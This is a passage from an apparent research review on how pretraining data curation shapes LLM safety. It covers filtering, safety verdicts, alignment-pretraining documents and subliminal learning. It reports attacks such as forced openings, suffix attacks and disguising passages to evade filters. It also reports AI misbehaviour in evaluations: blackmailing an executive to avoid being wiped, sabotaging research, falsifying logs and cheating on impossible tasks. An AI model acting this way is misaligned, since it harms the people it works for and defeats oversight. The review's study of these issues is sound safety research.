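After fine-tuning on mathematics, the safest model under ordinary sampling was the one whose additions began after 20 per cent of pretraining. The researchers suggest that earlier additions may compete with learning basic language and produce shallow rules about safety, but they did not test this explanation. The start time made no noticeable difference to the success of automated attacks on models that used ordinary sampling. A better schedule can therefore help a model keep refusing harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but does not replace a defence against deliberate attack.

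### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Rewriting and refusal dialogues both deal with text that someone has recognised as harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to give harmful answers from a corpus with no harmful text. They couldn't test this on real web text, because nobody can be sure what it contains, so they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 invented health outcomes, some of them marked as harmful.

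Templates turned the links between compounds and outcomes into training text. A forward statement starts with a compound and gives its outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". A reverse statement starts with an outcome and names a compound that causes it. Forward statements about harmful outcomes count as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. Only reverse statements about harmful outcomes are forbidden, because they reveal how to cause the harm.

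To see why deleting the forbidden statements may not work, let $R$ be the set of all pairs $(a, c)$ in which compound $a$ causes outcome $c$. The two kinds of question ask for

$$\text{forward: } \{c : (a,c)\in R\} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \{a : (a,c)\in R\}$$

Both answers come from the same set $R$, so someone who has every forward statement can work out every reverse one. The model has to learn to make that inference, and it gets plenty of practice from safe outcomes. For example, the corpus might state both that drug A lowers blood pressure and that lower blood pressure can result from drug A. If the model learns the general pattern, it can apply it to heart failure and name drug B as a cause.

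The corpus may have made this easier because it included statements that pair a compound with an outcome without indicating which causes which. If the filter kept these statements for harmful outcomes, they gave the model part of the reverse link directly.

The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then post-trained them to answer permitted questions and refuse forbidden ones. All the models refused direct requests. The team then attacked them in two ways. One attack forced the answer to begin with an innocuous opening, such as "The", and let the model continue. The other fine-tuned the model on harmless data from the same world. An attack counted as successful only if the model named a compound that really causes the outcome.

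| Treatment of the pretraining text | Success with forced opening | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about harmful outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Forbidden statements removed, safety verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Guessing cannot explain the success rate of 30.6 per cent. On average, about 13 compounds cause a given outcome on their own, so a random pick would be right about once in 750 attempts. The model had inferred facts that the filter was supposed to keep from it.

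Rewriting statements gave worse results than deleting them. The rewritten statements described the harmful outcome as dangerous, but if they still named the compound, the model learned the forbidden link between the compound and the outcome along with the warning.

Removing everything about harmful outcomes worked because it removed the facts. It also cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training data, but the loss may be confined to one kind of question. The permitted questions include forward questions about harmful outcomes, which this model had no way to answer. If the three kinds of permitted question count equally, failing all of those and nothing else would lower accuracy to about 49 per cent. The filter may therefore have removed only the model's knowledge of side effects, which a patient might ask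 about.

In this artificial world, every link is easy to reverse. Causing real harm often takes several steps and practical skill, so a real model may infer less. But the same problem exists outside the experiment, since a poisoner can learn which two medicines to combine from a leaflet that warns against taking them together.

### Safety verdicts inside the training text

The last row of the table shows the team's own method, safety reflection pretraining, which adds safety verdicts to the corpus without changing its wording. The team split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. They inserted "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each segment, along with the type of harm if there was one. They followed each unsafe verdict with the token that normally ends a document, so the model learns to stop there.

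Post-training uses the same format. Each example answer begins with a verdict on the request and includes further verdicts later on. The finished model writes its own verdicts as it answers, and an "Unsafe" verdict ends the answer. Unlike the harmfulness tag, this works with ordinary sampling, without a special search.

In MedSafetyWorld, the model with verdicts learned from the same statements as the model with the narrow filter and scored 75.0 per cent on permitted questions. It could presumably still work out which compounds cause harm, but it usually stopped before naming one.

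The team also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, adding verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. The suffix attacks append an optimised string of characters to the request, and the last two columns show results on two sets of requests.

| Verdicts added in | Forced opening | Suffix attack, DirectHarm4 | Suffix attack, AdvBench |
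|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection when post-training lacked them, because ordinary post-training teaches the model to answer without verdicts. Most of the improvement came from adding verdicts in post-training, which cut the success rate of forced-opening attacks from 64.2 to 17.7 per cent. Adding them in pretraining as well more than halved that rate.

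The curated text did reduce harmful continuations before post-training. When given the openings of harmful texts that Maini and colleagues wrote, the base model with verdicts produced harmful continuations 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent without verdicts. The 9.9 per cent rate is far below the 44 per cent that Maini and colleagues measured for their standard model, so rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

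Pretraining seems to help mainly by giving the model more varied training in recognising harm. The model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training identified 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, against 80.4 per cent for the model that saw them only in post-training. The classifier that supplied the verdicts identified 91.3 per cent, so the model had learned nearly all it could from those verdicts, and it probably misses much of what the classifier misses.

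The model with verdicts responded helpfully to 96.0 per cent of everyday requests, slightly more than the model without them, so the verdicts did not make it refuse more. They also reduced attack success at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But among models that saw verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at recognising harm, so larger models may need less pretraining on verdicts.

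The method's resistance to fine-tuning depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The team assumed that customers fine-tune through the developer's own service, where the developer can mix about 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data and start every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. With both precautions, the attack success rate was zero after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75 and 79.5 per cent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without either precaution.

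### Knowledge and propensity

*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for why these results seem to conflict with the success of filtering in biology. Filtering can durably prevent a model from acquiring knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so filtering does not reliably prevent it. For propensities, some exposure to bad examples may even help, as in the experiments that added 4chan text.

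Removing harmful pages from the training data might not be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. A model learns to be helpful from millions of harmless pages that answer questions, explain procedures and solve problems. Removing the harmful pages hardly affects this helpfulness, and the model can still apply it to a burglar's request.

*Deep Ignorance* tested its hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, was effective on these models. The paper warns that results from models of this size may not hold for the largest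 ones.

The hypothesis concerns protection that lasts under attack. It is consistent with the earlier finding that filtering makes base models less toxic on ordinary prompts, because filtering can make toxic output rarer without making it hard for an attacker to elicit.

MedSafetyWorld is harder to reconcile with the other half of the hypothesis. The forbidden facts were precise, yet the model learned many of them even after the filter had removed every statement of them in the forbidden form. The hypothesis still holds if the "small part of the corpus" includes every document from which a model could infer the facts. The broad filter removed all of those documents and worked. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* was also broad, and some of the text it seemed to remove needlessly may have allowed such inferences.

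The distinction also explains why rewriting helped in the study by Maini and colleagues but did worse than deletion in MedSafetyWorld. Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, while an attack in MedSafetyWorld succeeded only if the answer was correct. Rewriting changes how a model responds on a subject but keeps most of the facts in the training data. It can therefore make a model more likely to refuse, but it is a poor way to prevent the model from learning those facts.

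If a harmful answer can be inferred from facts that people need, a filter must either remove those facts or leave the model able to infer the answer. If the facts stay, the model has to judge each request. In the experiments with verdicts, pretraining text improved the model's judgement, but this protected the finished model only when post-training taught it to use that judgement.

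## Shaping a model's tendencies with text about AI

Refusing harmful requests protects against users who want to do harm. Developers also worry about harm that no user asked for, such as a model deceiving its supervisors or resisting a shutdown while working on its own. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what the developers intended. A requirement to avoid it concerns what a model tends to do, so removing dangerous facts from the training data would not meet it.

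The web is full of text about machines that misbehave, from science fiction to technical papers on how AI systems might go wrong. A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" predicts how a document with that opening would continue, so it may reproduce the misbehaviour that people expect of an AI. This possibility is called self-fulfilling misalignment, which *Alignment Pretraining* credits to a March 2025 essay by Alexander Turner. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

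### Models that differ only in their text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, reports the first controlled test. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI.

The team trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with text about AI removed. They used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "manipulates". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, much of it neutral writing about technology.

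Two more models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in the negative version and the aligned one in the positive version, which also explains why the AI avoided the alternative. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots.

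The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many goals, such as resources or survival. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the team generated about 2,800 documents of each version for each of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

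The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results after identical post-training, with the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Text about AI | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
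| Negative added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Negative added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Negative added in a short final stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Positive added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Positive added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Positive added in a short final stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
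| Filtered, positive added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50 per cent. The ordinary base model's 45 per cent therefore does not mean that it tends to misbehave. That model was also the most swayed by the order of the options, so some of the improvement in the other models may come from reading the question better. Guessing cannot explain the 73.5 per cent, however, so negative documents can teach a model to prefer the misaligned action.

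### Filtering compared with adding

Filtering lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 points, and adding positive documents lowered them by 36. When the two were combined, nearly all the benefit came from the added documents. Filtering lowered misaligned choices by only another 5 points, or about 2 after post-training.

Removing every account of an AI facing such a choice leaves the model to generalise from text about other things, as filtering out the requests for a taunt did. The positive documents show the model which choice to make.

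A model could generalise from text about people, which a filter for text about AI would miss. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories that contained no AI. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When all the stories were benign, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent. The assistant also took on habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, presumably because the helpful characters resembled it.

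The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* was also too broad to isolate the effect of negative text, because it removed neutral and favourable text about AI too. On personality questions addressed to an AI, the model trained on the filtered data gave answers closer to chance, and the team suspects that it had learned little about how an AI should behave. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the removed text contains most of the information about which AI actions people consider harmful. The team replied that it did not expect to recommend filtering, and worried that a filtered model would be worse at advising people about the risks of AI.

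### After further training

Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations followed by preference training with DPO. Afterwards, the model trained on positive documents throughout was still far better than the ordinary one, at 12 against 41 per cent. In base models, 500 million tokens of documents added late in training had more effect than eleven times as much text spread over the whole of training. But after post-training, the model trained on positive documents throughout did best, closely followed by the one trained on them in a short final stage.

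These results provide little evidence on whether curated text can do better than post-training aimed at the same behaviour, because the safety examples in the post-training data covered misuse and toxic language, not AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. A comparison with the released model OLMo 3 7B is also a reason for caution. That model is similar in size but more capable, and the team borrowed its post-training recipe. It chose the misaligned action 13.6 per cent of the time under the same instruction without having seen the positive documents, though it had gone through a round of reinforcement learning that the team left out.

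Unexpectedly, the model trained on negative documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary model, 27 per cent against 41. The team compares this to the experiments in which 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify. But models given negative documents only late in training did worse than the ordinary one, and the team trained just one model for each condition, so the first result may be due to chance.

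When the team fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python code, misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The first draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, from December 2025, had reported that less of this training returned the ordinary model to its base rate, but the revised experiments did not find this.

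Fine-tuning a model on bad medical, financial or sports advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The models here still showed it, whatever text about AI was in their pretraining data, and no version was consistently more resistant than the others.

Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the model trained on the positive documents throughout, and to 47 per cent when they were added late. Most of the drop was on two tests of science and everyday physical reasoning. The team did not repeat the runs, so it could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

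### How close the documents were to the test

The positive documents and the article questions described the same scenarios. The textbook questions were new, but they had the same format and covered the same worries about AI. In a comment on the draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, Fabien Roger guessed that much of the effect came from this similarity.

One of the paper's experiments fits his guess. The team tried fiction in midtraining, including old novels rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, and it worked much less well than the scenario documents. The team offers a second explanation, that a long story is mostly plot and scenery, with few words about how the AI behaves. Both explanations may be right. The documents had a modest effect on personality test results, and post-training removed most of it.

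All the questions were also single-turn choices between two written options. The models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the experiment measured which action they picked, not whether they would behave that way as agents.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used harder tests to measure the documents' effects. Korbak and colleagues started from a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative ones. They left this step out for a third copy.

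All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The team left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models finished with similar scores on science questions and competitive programming.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on positive documents did best and the one trained on negative documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. Even the model trained on negative documents usually chose the aligned action.

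Seven further tests used chat. Among other things, they checked whether the model obeyed OpenAI's published rules, deceived users in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, or would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on positive documents and the one trained on negative documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The positive-document model did better on the blackmail test, and the negative-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven, both models equalled or beat the model with no added documents.

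The last group of tests ran the models as agents. In some, the models could break rules in secret, and in others they were given programming tasks that were impossible without cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on positive documents was the least likely to falsify logs, but it did worst on a task that required checking long documents. On both the chat and the agent tests, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents had.

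OpenAI says it has no good explanation for why negative documents sometimes helped. It suggests that either kind of document makes misbehaving AI more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour faster from reinforcement learning. That would fit the chat results, where training on the subject seemed to matter more than how the stories ended.

The company calls the results preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and the effects of text inserted earlier might last longer. It also says such documents may teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it, in which case better scores would not mean better behaviour.

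### Documents that explain a developer's principles

Two months later, Anthropic reported a success with different documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were trying to fix a failure in Claude 4 models. In one test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Claude 4 models often threatened to reveal the affair.

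Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in a situation unlike any chat, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In a related test, which tempted the model to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This result is indirect evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment in a commercial model.

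As a remedy, they trained a base model on two kinds of invented text. Some documents discussed the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have. Others were stories about AIs that behave admirably, and these explained the reasons for each decision. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After a little ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the documents.

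This is the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of curated text alone on an agent's behaviour, because a base model needs some post-training before it can work as an agent. The improvement is large, but a model that uses blackmail in one in five cases would not meet any sensible requirement.

Example conversations did at least as well, although the starting points differ too much for a direct comparison with the documents. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chat in which it advises users who face ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests of this kind fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The company uses both kinds of text.

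Google DeepMind had more difficulty with a similar method. Its *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. The documents improved results on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on chat examples improved results on all of them. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and some early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. The first midtrained models could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

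### Why the studies disagree

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | Accounts of an AI making a choice | The same accounts | Discussions of Claude's principles, stories of admirable AIs |
| When added | Throughout, or near the end | After pretraining | After pretraining |
| Later training | Example conversations, preference pairs | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
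| Test furthest from the text | Textbook questions | Agent tasks | Agent tasks |
| Effect on that test | 40% to 6% misaligned, before post-training | No significant difference | 65% to 19% blackmail, before reinforcement learning |

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. When they used the same test, both found effects in the same direction. OpenAI found no benefit on its chat and agent tests, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not include, so differences in how closely the tests resembled the training documents can explain most of the disagreement.

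Anthropic's stories were also far from the blackmail test, so distance cannot explain its result. The kind of document is a likelier reason. The accounts that OpenAI used show an unnamed or invented AI making one decision, while Anthropic's text describes a whole character and its reasons, and gives that character the name the model will later use for itself. This explanation is a guess, because no published experiment has compared the two kinds of text under the same training.

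The results also show no consistent trend with model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to limit which bad habits a model would pick up from later training. The method worked in a 120-billion-parameter model but not reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

When the text is added may matter more on unfamiliar tests. Minder and colleagues compared adding their comments in an assistant's voice from the start of pretraining with adding them only in midtraining. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the 3-billion-parameter model that had them from the start chose the risky action 18 points less often than a model without them. Adding them only in midtraining brought no improvement. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger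 one. It also depended on post-training with answers in the same voice, and nobody has tested whether it persists after reinforcement learning.

Later training is the other strong candidate explanation. Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, not the tendencies described in the text the model had been trained on.

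In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

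They then replaced 164 of those assignments (2 per cent) with ones where the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also produced only partial compliance with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules, they raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the same model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first.

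Baines and colleagues studied simple tasks, mostly with one run per condition, and they expect large companies to have better methods. But a commercial model goes through far more post-training than theirs did, and some of it is likely to reward a motive that the documents argue against. A developer who relies on documents about good behaviour therefore has to check the later training data for examples that contradict them. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not believe their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

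### Whether models will believe the documents

All these methods depend on text that a language model invented. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on LessWrong, argues that relying on such text could become dangerous as models grow more perceptive. The events in these documents appear nowhere else in the corpus, so a capable model could recognise them as fabrications and come to distrust the developer who planted the documents. The harm would be hard to notice, because the model might still give the desired answers.

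One reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* is that the developer need not deceive the model and can say openly that the stories are synthetic. The reply cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well this kind of training worked. Anthropic's stories were plainly fictional and still reduced blackmail, so models do not currently seem to need to take such text as fact to learn from it.

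## Facts and traits learned from data that passes the filter

A curator can find a story about a well-behaved AI by reading it, because the story shows the behaviour that its author hopes to teach. Filters also rely on a document's content to indicate what a model will learn from it, but the two do not always match.

GPT-2 learned some French in pretraining from English pages that contained French sentences, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", which Rathi and Radford quote. This is a mild case, because a close reader could still see the French and a token filter could remove it. Other facts and traits are harder to find in the data, because the text only implies them or shows no trace of them at all.

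### Working out a missing fact

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a fact that none of its training documents stated. They called Paris "City 50337", gave four other large cities similar code names, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between a code-named city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away.

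When asked which city it was, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. They also assigned a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although no training document contained either question.

The models seem to have made the inference during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the team instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing. In another task, models trained on the results of coin tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, with 90 per cent confidence, takes at least 122 tosses, far more than one document held. The models were not very accurate when asked about the bias, but the probabilities they gave were enough to identify which coin they had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all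 8 GPT-4 models.

These results all come from fine-tuning on data that contained little except hints. In a pretraining corpus, hints about a pathogen would be scattered among millions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make the inference harder, though the variety might also help, and they doubted that models of the time could infer anything as complex as a real hazard. The best evidence from pretraining is MedSafetyWorld, where small models reversed forbidden links after seeing many permitted examples of the same reversal. Reversing a link takes one step, whereas locating a city requires combining many documents.

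GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but evidence on later models is thin. One finding is that models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts this as the same kind of inference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results on models' ability to combine facts. Its largest models had 8 billion parameters and were pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. A prompt gave them three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that took two steps to work out. When they had to answer immediately, none reliably beat random guessing.

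Those facts were in the prompt, so this test provides little evidence about hints absorbed in training. Neither experiment let the models write out their reasoning, which current commercial models usually do. A model that can recall the hints one at a time and combine them in writing may recover more than either result suggests.

Image generators can also draw features of a character when their training data contains no copyrighted images of that character. The developers of CommonCanvas-XL-C trained its image-generating network on Creative Commons photographs, without any copyrighted images of the cartoon character SpongeBob. According to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), the model still draws his yellow skin, two front teeth and white shirt with a tie, probably because some of the licensed photographs share features with him.

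### Passages that survive removal

A curator who knows the exact text to remove can search the corpus for it. The standard test is whether two texts share a run of consecutive tokens.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The team then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data and pretrained a new model.

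The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word. Deleting every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage cut this share to about 1 per cent.

For every passage the team looked up that the models could still reproduce after filtering, the corpus held near-copies that the search had missed because of small differences, so the models had not reinvented the text. Under the strictest filter, the passages they still reproduced were increasingly sequences that any model could predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. The failure therefore lay mostly in the matching. Looser matching largely fixes it but also removes harmless text, because five-token phrases recur all over the web.

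An attacker can disguise a passage to get it past such a search. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to be in existing models' training data, made 2,000 corrupted copies of each, and fine-tuned models on them. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one original after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, and larger models tended to do better. Such copies would make up a much smaller share of a web corpus, so it is unclear how many an attacker would have to plant.

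### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but a list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls, though it had never seen the instruction.

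The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all its parameters freely, and 87 per cent of the time when training used the smallest low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts each update to a few directions. More sequences strengthened the effect, but full training needed orders of magnitude more than a small adapter did.

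Subliminal learning is fragile, but it does not need an adapter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it under full training in Pythia-160M, a small base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had found no transfer with full training and regarded the whole effect as a fragile by-product of adapters. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt it was trained with, but in only 12.9 per cent without that prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

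To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These scrambled lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another family, OLMo. A filter that judges one list at a time cannot detect a signal that lies in number frequencies across the whole collection.

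Ordinary prose can also pass on a preference, but it tends to contain signs of that preference. In a method called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and a judge model given the target removes any answer with even a subtle sign of it. A student model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, sometimes even when it is a different model from the teacher. Feng and colleagues report that, in later checks, people and language models could often identify traces of the preference by reading the answers, so a better filter might prevent the transfer.

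Selection can plant a preference even when nobody writes anything for the purpose. Logit-linear selection starts with an existing collection of prompts $p$, each with a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. It gives each pair a score for how much an instruction $s$, such as "You love owls", shifts a model $\pi$ towards the preferred answer:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

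A student model trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can learn the preference. A developer who selects data for one quality could, in principle, accidentally teach the model another.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about when this happens. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters from which both models start, and let $\theta_0 + \delta$ be the teacher's parameters after a small change that gave it a trait. For some input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

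$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student moves in the teacher's direction whenever $\delta$ affects the outputs on $x$, and it never moves the opposite way. This holds whatever $x$ is about, so filtering by subject cannot prevent it. A student that starts from different parameters has a different $J$, and the product can then have either sign.

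The guarantee covers one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it may not hold throughout training once the teacher's parameters have moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same random parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

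The student then classified digits with 55 per cent accuracy on average, against 10 per cent for guessing, although its training had included no digits. Its updates pointed towards classifying digits on 78 per cent of steps, though only very slightly (the average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from the updates, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

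In the owl experiment, the teacher and student have the same parameters and only the instruction differs, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the preference spreads because the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector never made the untrained model prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Traits that a fixed vector cannot produce may therefore not spread this way.

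Tang and colleagues measured how much shared starting parameters matter in Pythia models. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and order of training data, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer from number lists therefore does not require shared starting parameters, but it is far stronger with them. Sharing them gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text.

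A developer who pretrains a new model starts from fresh random parameters, so text from an earlier model should usually transmit little through this channel. The risk is greater if a developer midtrains or post-trains a model on text written by another copy of it. Pythia checkpoints from early in pretraining also picked up little from number lists, but the effect rose sharply in later checkpoints. However, all of these experiments trained students on number lists alone, rather than on lists mixed into a pretraining corpus.

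### From one bad habit to many

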